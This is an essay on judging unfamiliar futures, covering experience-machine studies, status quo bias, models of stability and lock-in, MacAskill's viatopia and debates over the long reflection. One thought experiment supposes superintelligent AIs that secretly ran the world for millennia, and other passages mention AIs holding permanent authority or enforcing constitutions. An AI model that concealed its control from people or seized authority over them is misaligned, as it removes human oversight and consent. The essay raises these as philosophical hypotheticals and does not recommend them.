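Experiments can show how much people's starting point affects their judgements of a strange life. In the best-known case, Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, while you floated in a tank and believed that everything was real. Nozick expected people to refuse, and many philosophers have taken such refusals as proof that a good life requires more than good experiences. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave the story to first-year university students, and 84% of them (66 out of 79) preferred reality.

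But those students also already lived in reality. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the story by asking participants to imagine learning that their whole life so far had come from a machine, and to decide whether to leave it. If people simply valued reality, nearly all of them should have left. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 54% chose reality when they knew nothing about their real life, 13% when they would wake up in a maximum security prison, and 50% when they would wake up as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

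De Brigard concluded that people are attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. But *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) notes that each of his groups had only 24 students, so the gap between 54% and 50% is one person. The margin of error on the 54% is about 20 percentage points either way. The result also doesn't show that people place no value on reality, because about half of the students were willing to give up everything they knew for a real life they knew nothing about.

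Another problem, raised by the philosopher Basil Smith, is that anyone who left De Brigard's machine would also lose every relationship they had. Smith tested similar stories on people of various backgrounds in two countries. When he stressed that participants would have to start life again, 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% of students in De Brigard's closest version. The basic finding therefore extends beyond students, but it may have as much to do with friends and family as with a general dislike of change.

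Dan Weijers has tried to separate these causes. In an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, he argued that status quo bias best explained why people refuse the machine. His later experiments suggest that it is only one of several causes. In one round, students advised a stranger called Boris. When reality was Boris's existing life, 48% thought he should connect to the machine, compared with 60% when neither life was the status quo.

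Weijers later compared Nozick's original story with his own least biased version, and found that the share of people who favoured the machine was 40 percentage points higher with his. He attributed 16 of those points to removing irrelevant details, 12 to having people choose for a stranger rather than for themselves, and 12, less than a third of the difference, to removing status quo bias.

His 2018 experiments, with American adults online, tested the importance of relationships. The next table compares the main results.

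| What participants had to consider | Participants | Share who favoured reality |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original story | 79 students | 84% |
| Leaving the machine for an unknown real life | 24 students | 54% |
| Leaving it for prison | 24 students | 13% |
| Leaving it for a rich artist's life in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| A clearer version of Nozick's story | 140 US adults | 58% |
| The same, but family and friends have all entered machines of their own | 101 US adults | 32% |

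In the last two versions, participants had to ignore the effects on other people and say what would be best for themselves. Even so, support for reality fell by 26 points when it meant living without their family and friends. Wanting to stay with people you love isn't a bias, and Scheffler would see it as a good reason to keep the life you have. De Brigard still defends his original argument in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), but adds that people may also refuse the machine because they dislike risk.

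We could reverse the Protected Minority in the same way. In the reversed case, we learn that superintelligent AIs have secretly run the world for thousands of years and now offer to hand control to humans. Health, wealth and safety would stay the same. Someone who would accept probably values human control, because they would be giving up the arrangement they were used to. Someone who would decline, but objects to AIs taking control in our world, may be objecting mainly to the change.

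### What people imagine when they imagine the future

People may also misjudge unfamiliar futures because they assume the future will be much like today. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) provides some evidence of this. In its survey of 183 Americans about human extinction, the average participant expected the future to be only slightly better than the present if humanity survived. Those who expected a better future also thought extinction would be worse.

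The main experiments used a thought experiment by Derek Parfit. Participants ranked three outcomes, and most put them in this order, from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who choose the latter think that extinction is uniquely bad, since humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe.

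Some participants read only the descriptions. Others also read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if it survived. Another group read that survivors would live for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", without war, crime or sadness. The table shows the share in each group who thought extinction was uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the obvious order.

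| Participants | Bare description | Reminder of the long term | Very good future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,251 British adults | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| 855 US adults | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| 196 Oxford students | 37% | – | 77% |
| 71 people devoted to reducing existential risk | 86% | – | 95% |

The same team ran the American and Oxford studies as replications, and describing a very good future had a large effect in all three general samples. Among British adults, about half of the increase came from simply mentioning the long term. Schubert, Caviola and Faber think people otherwise focus on the victims. When the catastrophe killed zebras instead of humans, the share who thought extinction was uniquely bad rose to 44% in Britain and 35% in the United States.

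These people may simply have failed to imagine a future very different from the present until someone described one, rather than preferring the present. A better description would fix that. Someone with status quo bias, however, might understand a future perfectly and still reject it because it would be a change.

The experiment can't show whether people would recognise a very good future, because the researchers told them it was better in every way. Participants didn't have to decide whether AIs should be in charge or whether anyone had redesigned people's desires, which are the questions that divide people over the Protected Minority and the Contented Population.

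### Loving the new and hating the present

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that critics of enhancement could accuse its supporters of a bias in favour of the new. We can adapt the reversal test to look for this bias. Suppose an enthusiast would be thrilled if humanity merged into a single culture, and equally thrilled if it split into a thousand species. The enthusiast must then believe that both more and less diversity would be better than today's amount. That would be as much of a coincidence as today's amount being better than both.

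Novelty is also a poor reason to want an end state in particular. A world of floating cities and shared minds may sound exciting today, but it would be ordinary to someone born there 100,000 years after it began. If its appeal depends on being different from 2026, nearly everyone who lives there won't experience that appeal. Its strangeness also can't be much of a drawback to people who have never known anything else.

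A different mistake is to call a future ideal because it solves today's problems. The very good future in the extinction experiments had no war, crime, depression or sadness, and its people were much happier. The Contented Population could match that whole description, and even an empty planet would have no war, crime or sadness. We can know that a future lacks these problems and still know little about what people would do all day, how they would treat digital minds or whether they could still change their society.

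People also have different complaints about the present. Someone with a painful illness may be drawn to the medicine of the Protected Minority and care little about who governs distant galaxies, while someone who has lived under a dictatorship may first notice the lack of control. Each knows something important about what makes life bad. But a society in which everyone is healthy, or everyone is free, still has to choose between futures that differ in other ways, and today's complaints help little with that choice.

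### When the bias is gone

Removing a bias usually weakens an argument without proving the opposite. Philosophers had treated people's refusal to enter the original experience machine as decisive evidence against the view that only experiences matter. When Weijers revised the scenario to reduce bias, opinion was roughly evenly divided. He concluded that his least biased version gives no strong evidence for or against that view, so the people who still preferred reality may have been right.

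The same would be true if we successfully debiased people's views about AI. Suppose 80% of people reject the Protected Minority when they imagine it as a change, but only 45% would leave it if they had always lived there. We would know that the first figure greatly exaggerates how much people care about human control, but not which group had judged the Protected Minority correctly, or whether the AIs were filling the other galaxies with anything worthwhile. Two people with no status quo bias could still disagree about the Protected Minority if one thinks value grows with every galaxy and the other thinks one flourishing galaxy is enough.

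## Is a future better for being stable?

Whether a good future should last as long as possible depends on what would replace it, though even someone with no bias towards the present may assume that it should.

### When lasting longer helps

We can show this with a simple model of our own. Suppose a civilisation has *T* years ahead of it. Its present state is worth *v* a year and lasts for *m* of those years on average. Whatever follows is worth *w* a year on average. The total value is then

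*vm* + *w*(*T* − *m*) = *wT* + (*v* − *w*)*m*.

If a state is worth *v* per year and its likely successor is worth *w*, each extra year the state lasts adds *v* − *w* to the total, so greater stability helps only if *v* exceeds *w*. Stability is therefore good in a dreary state if the likely successor is terrible, and bad in a delightful state if the likely successor is better.

Suppose an Abundant Liberal World treats its digital minds badly without realising it. It is worth only 0.3 a year, on a scale where a best feasible future averages 1 a year. The future will last a million years, and if nobody intervenes, this world will last for the first 1,000. There is then a 60% chance that people will correct their mistake, creating a world worth 0.8 a year, a 30% chance of another world worth 0.3, and a 10% chance of an Enforced Dictatorship worth 0. The expected value after the first 1,000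 years, *w*, is therefore 0.57 a year, and the expected total over the million years is about 570,000. Making the original world permanent would produce only 300,000.

Now suppose the same world has only a 20% chance of correcting the mistake and an 80% chance of the dictatorship. Then *w* is 0.16 and the total is about 160,000, so permanence would nearly double that total.

Daily life is identical in the two cases, so people need to know where their society is heading, as well as how well they live now, to decide whether they should make it permanent.

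The model leaves out the value of learning which case people are in. If they think the two cases are equally likely, leaving their world alone is worth about 365,000 on average, compared with 300,000 for making it permanent. But if they learned this before the 1,000 years were up, they could make the world permanent only in the second case, which would raise the average to about 435,000. This is a reason to wait, since people can usually make something permanent later but can't undo it afterward.

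It also leaves out the downsides of preventing change, which might require surveillance or bans on research. If these measures halved the value of life to 0.15 a year, making the world permanent would be slightly worse than leaving it alone, even in the second case.

The model also treats *w* as independent of *m*, but a dictatorship could use its extra years to destroy any chance of recovery, and a thoughtful society could use them to prepare a better successor. Adding up the years ignores their order, which matters to anyone who would rather see civilisation improve than decline.

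### Stable worlds that nobody wants

In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no participant can do better by changing only their own strategy. All the participants might still prefer a different equilibrium.

*The future of human evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how competition could produce such a world. Uploaded minds can copy themselves, and those that earn the most can afford the most copies. In one scenario, the minds replace parts of themselves with cheaper standard modules until nobody is conscious. In another, they stay conscious but give up humour, love, art and play because constant drudgery pays better. The resulting society could be far more complex and intelligent than ours, yet contain nothing we care about.

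A small competitive disadvantage would be enough to shrink a group's share of wealth to almost nothing. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One reinvests everything and grows by 3% a year, while the other spends a little on living well and grows by 2.7%. After 1,000 years, the second group has about 5% of the total wealth, and after 2,000 years about 0.3%, even though it has grown richer the whole time.

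Bostrom proposes changing the fitness function, which determines which beings multiply. For example, a government could tax those who do nothing but grow and subsidise those who also live well. A country that did this alone would fall behind the others, so he argues that under certain conditions only a globally coordinated policy could work. The policy would also have to last, because a single fast-growing lineage that escaped it could restart the competition. Avoiding one undesirable equilibrium could therefore require an institution powerful enough to create another, such as the Enforced Dictatorship.

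Good arrangements can be fragile. If every major power agreed to stop some dangerous line of research, all of them might be safer, but each would be tempted to continue in secret. That fragility would be a reason to strengthen the agreement, but it wouldn't make the safety any less valuable while it lasted. Stability determines how long an arrangement lasts, so it makes a good one more important and a bad one more harmful.

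### Should people build institutions to last?

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give reasons why stability could make a future better or worse. The main danger is that people will lock in bad values. These could be actively cruel, or they could overlook something worth creating and be too inflexible for anyone to correct the omission.

But some things, such as basic human rights, may be worth making permanent. People might also want a permanent ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation, since such weapons must not be used even once. And a society that refuses to stabilise anything can't rule out somebody locking in bad values later.

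Finnveden and colleagues add that a society with a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year will almost certainly enter one eventually. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the society would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding stable states for 100,000 years. Putting off the choice therefore cannot keep every option open forever. To stay out of such states for good, a society would have to make them permanently unlikely, which is already a kind of stability.

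As a compromise, they suggest an institution that is stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. In the model, *v* could then rise while the institution stayed in place. But building it might require some of the same methods as locking in a particular ideology. Whoever controlled the list of approved sources could also turn a protected democracy into a protected dictatorship by deleting one item.

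Many people may want to build something permanent. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every god except Aten, and gave his monuments names such as "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". After his death, Egyptians gradually returned to their old gods and demolished many of the monuments. A modern libertarian group might want permanent limits on interference with individuals, and people very unsure of their values might want to guarantee good conditions for future debate.

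Great wealth would make such plans more affordable, though Finnveden and colleagues think getting rivals to agree is a much larger obstacle than the expense. They also expect many of the costs to be fixed. Once governments had paid for ways to enforce treaties and inspect important AI systems, making an arrangement last a hundred times longer might cost little more. People could then choose permanence because it was cheap, before they knew whether *v* was greater than *w*.

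### Proposals that leave final values open

Some visions of a good future describe a specific outcome, such as a bargain in which humans accept a fixed share of the universe and AIs take the rest. Others describe a process and leave the outcome to the people who take part in it. Supporters of a specific outcome may be willing to close off other options to reach it, which supporters of a process see as the main danger.

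The best-known process is the long reflection. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry written for effective altruists, describes it as a period in which humanity works out how best to realise its potential. It would begin once people had reduced existential risk to an acceptable level, and come before any irreversible project to arrange the universe according to their values. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes a description from the Global Priorities Institute in which people might first improve their own cognitive abilities, and might postpone deciding whether to spread to the stars at all.

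In Nozick's framework, voluntary communities each pursue their own idea of the good life, and none can impose its vision on the others. Scott Alexander's "Archipelago" is similar. MacAskill's version, the "morally exploratory world", adds the hope that the best societies will prevail over time because people will choose to live in them. But a community might also grow because it offers addictive entertainment or because its members have more children. Bostrom's scenarios show how far a future shaped by reproduction rates could diverge from what anyone values.

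MacAskill's viatopia covers both proposals. According to *Why viatopia is important*, he had previously described it as a state in which "society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes". The January 2026 essay for Forethought defines it more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. MacAskill puts our future at 5–10% on the same measure, assuming humanity survives, so reaching viatopia would improve our prospects at least fivefold.

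The exact definition includes some societies that the informal one seems to exclude. A society with a 55% chance of a best feasible future and a 45% chance of extinction would qualify, although it would be unsafe. So would an Abundant Liberal World worth 0.6 that could never change, although it would have no chance of a near-best future. For moral views under which futures can't be put on a numerical scale, MacAskill offers an alternative definition, which requires a very high chance of a near-best future and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. Neither society would meet this definition, so it may capture the idea of a waystation better.

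To work out what a viatopia would contain, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", things such as health and freedom of thought that people want whatever else they want. A society's equivalents might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and benefit from trade, and very little risk of catastrophe. To steer well, it would also need to keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect, help better arguments win, and be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements. Stability is only one item on this list and can conflict with others. For instance, new scientific knowledge can make catastrophes easier to cause.

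MacAskill contrasts this approach with two others. The first, utopianism, tries to design an ideal society and then build it, and it has a bad record. The second is gradual improvement, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". People solve the most urgent problems one by one, without a larger plan. MacAskill compares this to climbing the nearest slope without asking which hill is highest.

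MacAskill thinks gradual improvement would fail during the transition to superintelligence because many huge problems would arrive together. A government might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to improve security. Both would solve an urgent problem, so the government would need some idea of where society should be heading to choose between them. But Popper's gradual approach has an advantage that is also on MacAskill's list. Small reforms cause small mistakes, which people can notice and correct.

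In a response to the essay, Charbel Raphael suggests combining the approaches, with local experiments in living, a budget for solving the most pressing problems one at a time, and viatopia as a shared aim for the whole culture. He thinks the shared aim would be the hardest part because common values usually come from history rather than design, but he cites the UN Charter as a case where countries aligned without becoming uniform.

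MacAskill promised further essays on what a viatopia would look like in practice. His Forethought page, *William MacAskill*, lists several papers from later that month on institutions that might help, including one on a global convention to govern the intelligence explosion and another, with Rose Hadshar, on AGI and world government.

### Who decides when reflection ends?

A long reflection needs some rule for stopping. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, Hanson (2021) collects proposed lengths ranging from centuries to millions of years. He expects people to get used to a static world of debate, and many to come to see it as ideal. He warns that if ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to stop, and it might go on forever.

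The problem grows with the number of groups that must agree. If 100 groups each independently have a 99% chance of consenting, the chance that they all consent is only 37%. With 1,000 groups, it is about 1 in 23,000. A simple majority could decide much more easily, but then 51% of people could choose a permanent future for everyone else.

One solution is to make reflection end unless people renew it. In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, published by Forethought in October 2025, MacAskill imagines the leading country pausing AI development for a month as an intelligence explosion begins. Its leaders could then extend the pause by another month, and later by several. Or the country could invite representatives of every nation to spend a month writing a constitution for the world after AGI. If they needed longer, they could adopt a temporary constitution and renegotiate it after a year.

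A short pause is much easier to agree on than one that lasts for centuries, and each extension would draw on better information and more advanced AI advice. Having to renew the pause also removes Hanson's veto, because a minority could no longer keep the reflection going. But if each extension required a consensus, a minority could refuse to renew it, which would make stopping too soon a more likely mistake than reflecting for too long.

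A commenter on MacAskill's essay at Forethought had a more basic doubt about who "we" are. The commenter argued that if people could have a productive discussion about what future they want, they would already have had it, so expecting a useful consensus is itself utopian. MacAskill's proposals for short pauses partly avoid this problem, since people can agree to pause for another month without agreeing on a future, though they still need to agree that waiting is better than acting.

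Superintelligent AI might make the process much faster, and MacAskill suggests that the process may not need to last very long in calendar time. Stefan Torges disputes this in *How long is the long reflection?*, a November 2026 essay for Forethought, by distinguishing learning from becoming. Learning means acquiring more accurate beliefs, and AI could speed it up enormously. Becoming means changing what you value and how you decide, which Torges thinks requires experience and practice over something like a human lifetime.

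Suppose an AI simulates your future and tells you that, after enough reflection, you would want to fill the universe with a certain crystal. You don't value the crystal now, and this prediction gives you no reason to start. The AI could also simulate several ways of reflecting that led to different results, and you would have to decide which way to trust. That decision depends on your values, so if the AI made it for you, it would replace the reflection it was meant to speed up.

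Torges concludes that reflection could take only months if people handed nearly all of it to AI. In effect, they would give control of the future to versions of themselves with thousands of years more experience than they have. Those versions might be wiser, but they might want worlds that people today would find incomprehensible, and people today would have to live in those worlds with their present values.

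This argument assumes that a person's experience has to happen at ordinary human speed. Someone who became an upload and ran 1,000 times faster could live through 10,000 years of reflection in ten, and would have had the experiences instead of only hearing about their result. But people who stayed biological would have lived through only ten years and would have to decide whether to obey minds that had become strangers to them, so faster thinking wouldn't settle who should decide for everyone.

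Whoever designs the AI advisers would also have great influence. Wiblin, introducing a 2026 interview with MacAskill, says that hundreds of millions of people already consult AI about therapy, politics and how to treat others. If most people reflected with help from the same few systems, they could all pick up the same bias, and it could be mistaken for agreement.

### Holding off rivals and disasters

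Reflecting for 10,000 years would put a very small share of galaxies out of reach, as would the 1,000-year delay that Nesov considers. The chance that something goes wrong in the meantime matters far more.

If the risk of a permanent disaster is 1 in 100,000 a year, there is almost a 10% chance of one during a 10,000-year reflection. The reflection then has to raise the value of the future by more than about a tenth to be worthwhile. This may be easy if today's best guess would lead to a future worth 0.1 and reflection would lead to one worth 0.5. A million-year reflection is much harder to defend, because even a yearly risk of one in a million adds up to about a 63% chance of disaster.

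So the risk has to be extremely low before a long reflection starts, but getting it that low may require the decisions that people wanted to postpone. They might have to create a world government, decide who may settle space, or give AIs permanent authority over weapons. Each of these could shape everything that followed. A temporary arrangement would be less dangerous only if people could end it in practice.

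Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying events that would force civilisation onto a single path and preventing anyone from establishing an autocracy after AGI. It acknowledges that some of its ideas might conflict with reducing existential risk. For example, spreading access to powerful AI could make a takeover by one group harder but would also give more people the means to cause a catastrophe.

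Hanson doubts that a world like ours could prevent every practically irreversible change for centuries. He thinks we might be able to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, to allow more thought about especially important decisions. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that Hanson and supporters of a long reflection want different things, because he has little interest in steering the distant future towards present human values. This may explain why he sees less to gain from a long reflection, but it doesn't answer his objection that the necessary controls wouldn't work.

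Even if restrictions on physical progress did work, they might damage the thinking they were supposed to protect. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that they could undermine people's rationality and capacity for moral progress. This is plausible because people learn about ways of life partly by trying them. A society that debated the treatment of digital minds for 10,000 years but never allowed anyone to create one could refine its arguments and still have very little evidence for judging them.

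A narrower pause would be easier to maintain and would allow more experiments. People could keep inventing things, founding communities and settling nearby planets, while postponing only steps such as launching self-replicating probes to other galaxies or creating minds that could never change their goals. They would still have to stop every group from taking those steps, since even a single probe might be impossible to catch once launched.

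### Does protecting openness lock in liberal values?

A rule against imposing permanent rules must itself be permanent to work. Ord proposes a similar principle in *The Precipice*, that people should lock in only a commitment to minimising lock-in. Such a rule favours some values over others. For example, someone who believes that everyone must follow one religion to be saved would think that guaranteeing people can always leave it protects the worst possible mistake.

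Nozick's framework has the same problem. To protect people's right to leave, some authority has to be able to overrule every community, and nobody can escape that authority. It would also have to decide hard cases, such as whether parents may hide the outside world from their children. The parents might see protecting the children's freedom as imposing foreign values. If communities could create digital minds that never wanted to leave, the authority might also have to control which minds they created.

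Openness can also eliminate options slowly. Suppose a traditional community of a million people loses a tenth of each generation to the outside world and never replaces them. After 100 generations, about 27 people are left. The community's way of life is no longer available, even though nobody forced it to disappear. A reflection that lasted thousands of years could therefore reduce the variety of values represented in it, even if everyone was free throughout.

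The best defence of openness is that some commitments are easier to reverse than others. A free society can later choose to become a strict religious one if enough people are persuaded, but a strict religious society that has banned dissent may never be able to choose to become free. The rules that protect openness could, like most constitutions, be difficult but not impossible to change. For example, an amendment might need a large majority in two votes a century apart.

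This argument is more convincing in a world where governments can fall and generations replace each other. If loyal AIs enforced the constitution and the voters never died, a rule that needed a three-quarters majority to amend might never change. The people who wrote it would then have locked in their values in practice, even though they had allowed amendments.

People with very different aims could accept some protections more readily than others. Most would want to prevent extinction and a rival's takeover of the world, since either would defeat their own plans. Fewer would agree that every child should hear the arguments against their parents' religion. A period of reflection that guaranteed only safety and a ban on conquest would have wider support than one that also required liberal education, but people in closed communities might never get the chance to reflect.

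### Should a society ever settle?

MacAskill calls viatopia a waystation, which implies that society will eventually move on. Another commenter at Forethought asked whether it should instead be viatopia "all the way down", with no answer to how to live ever being final. Otherwise a civilisation might leave viatopia for a vision that seemed grand but was narrow, and lose the ability to see what it was missing.

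The case for settling is that reflection should eventually lead to something. To extend our model to show this, suppose a society is worth 0.3 a year while it reflects. If it settles after *t* years, the result is worth 0.9 − 0.6*e*<sup>−*t*/10,000</sup> a year, so each further century of reflection improves it by less than the one before. Over a million years, never settling gives a total of 300,000, settling after 10,000 years gives about 675,000, and settling after about 46,000 years gives the highest total, about 867,000.

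The figures are invented, but with any similar curve the best choice is to reflect for a small part of the available time and then act. The best choice changes if people can't tell where they are on the curve. After 46,000 years, another century of thought might seem almost worthless just before someone discovers that the whole civilisation has neglected something important.

The model also assumes that people have to stop thinking before they can act. *Thinking (ever better) will continue* questions the idea that people will reflect carefully for perhaps 100,000 years, largely solve ethics, and then spend the rest of time enjoying or implementing the answer. If working things out is part of what makes a civilisation valuable, a society that stopped would lose some of that value even if its answers were right. A society's annual value during reflection could also be much higher than 0.3,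 since people can have wonderful lives while still arguing about what matters most.

A society might also become stable without making change impossible, if its members kept debating and voting but reached the same conclusions each time. Forethought's definition could count this as lock-in, but unlike the Enforced Dictatorship, this society could still respond to a new and better argument.

People can't postpone every decision, because stars burn out and galaxies move out of reach. A society that never decides how to use them has in effect decided to leave them alone. It could instead send probes to claim distant galaxies and decide later how to use those galaxies. But the probes would have to wait, perhaps for millions of years, and then carry out instructions that nobody had written when they left. This could work only if people already knew how to build probes whose goals wouldn't change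 in the meantime.
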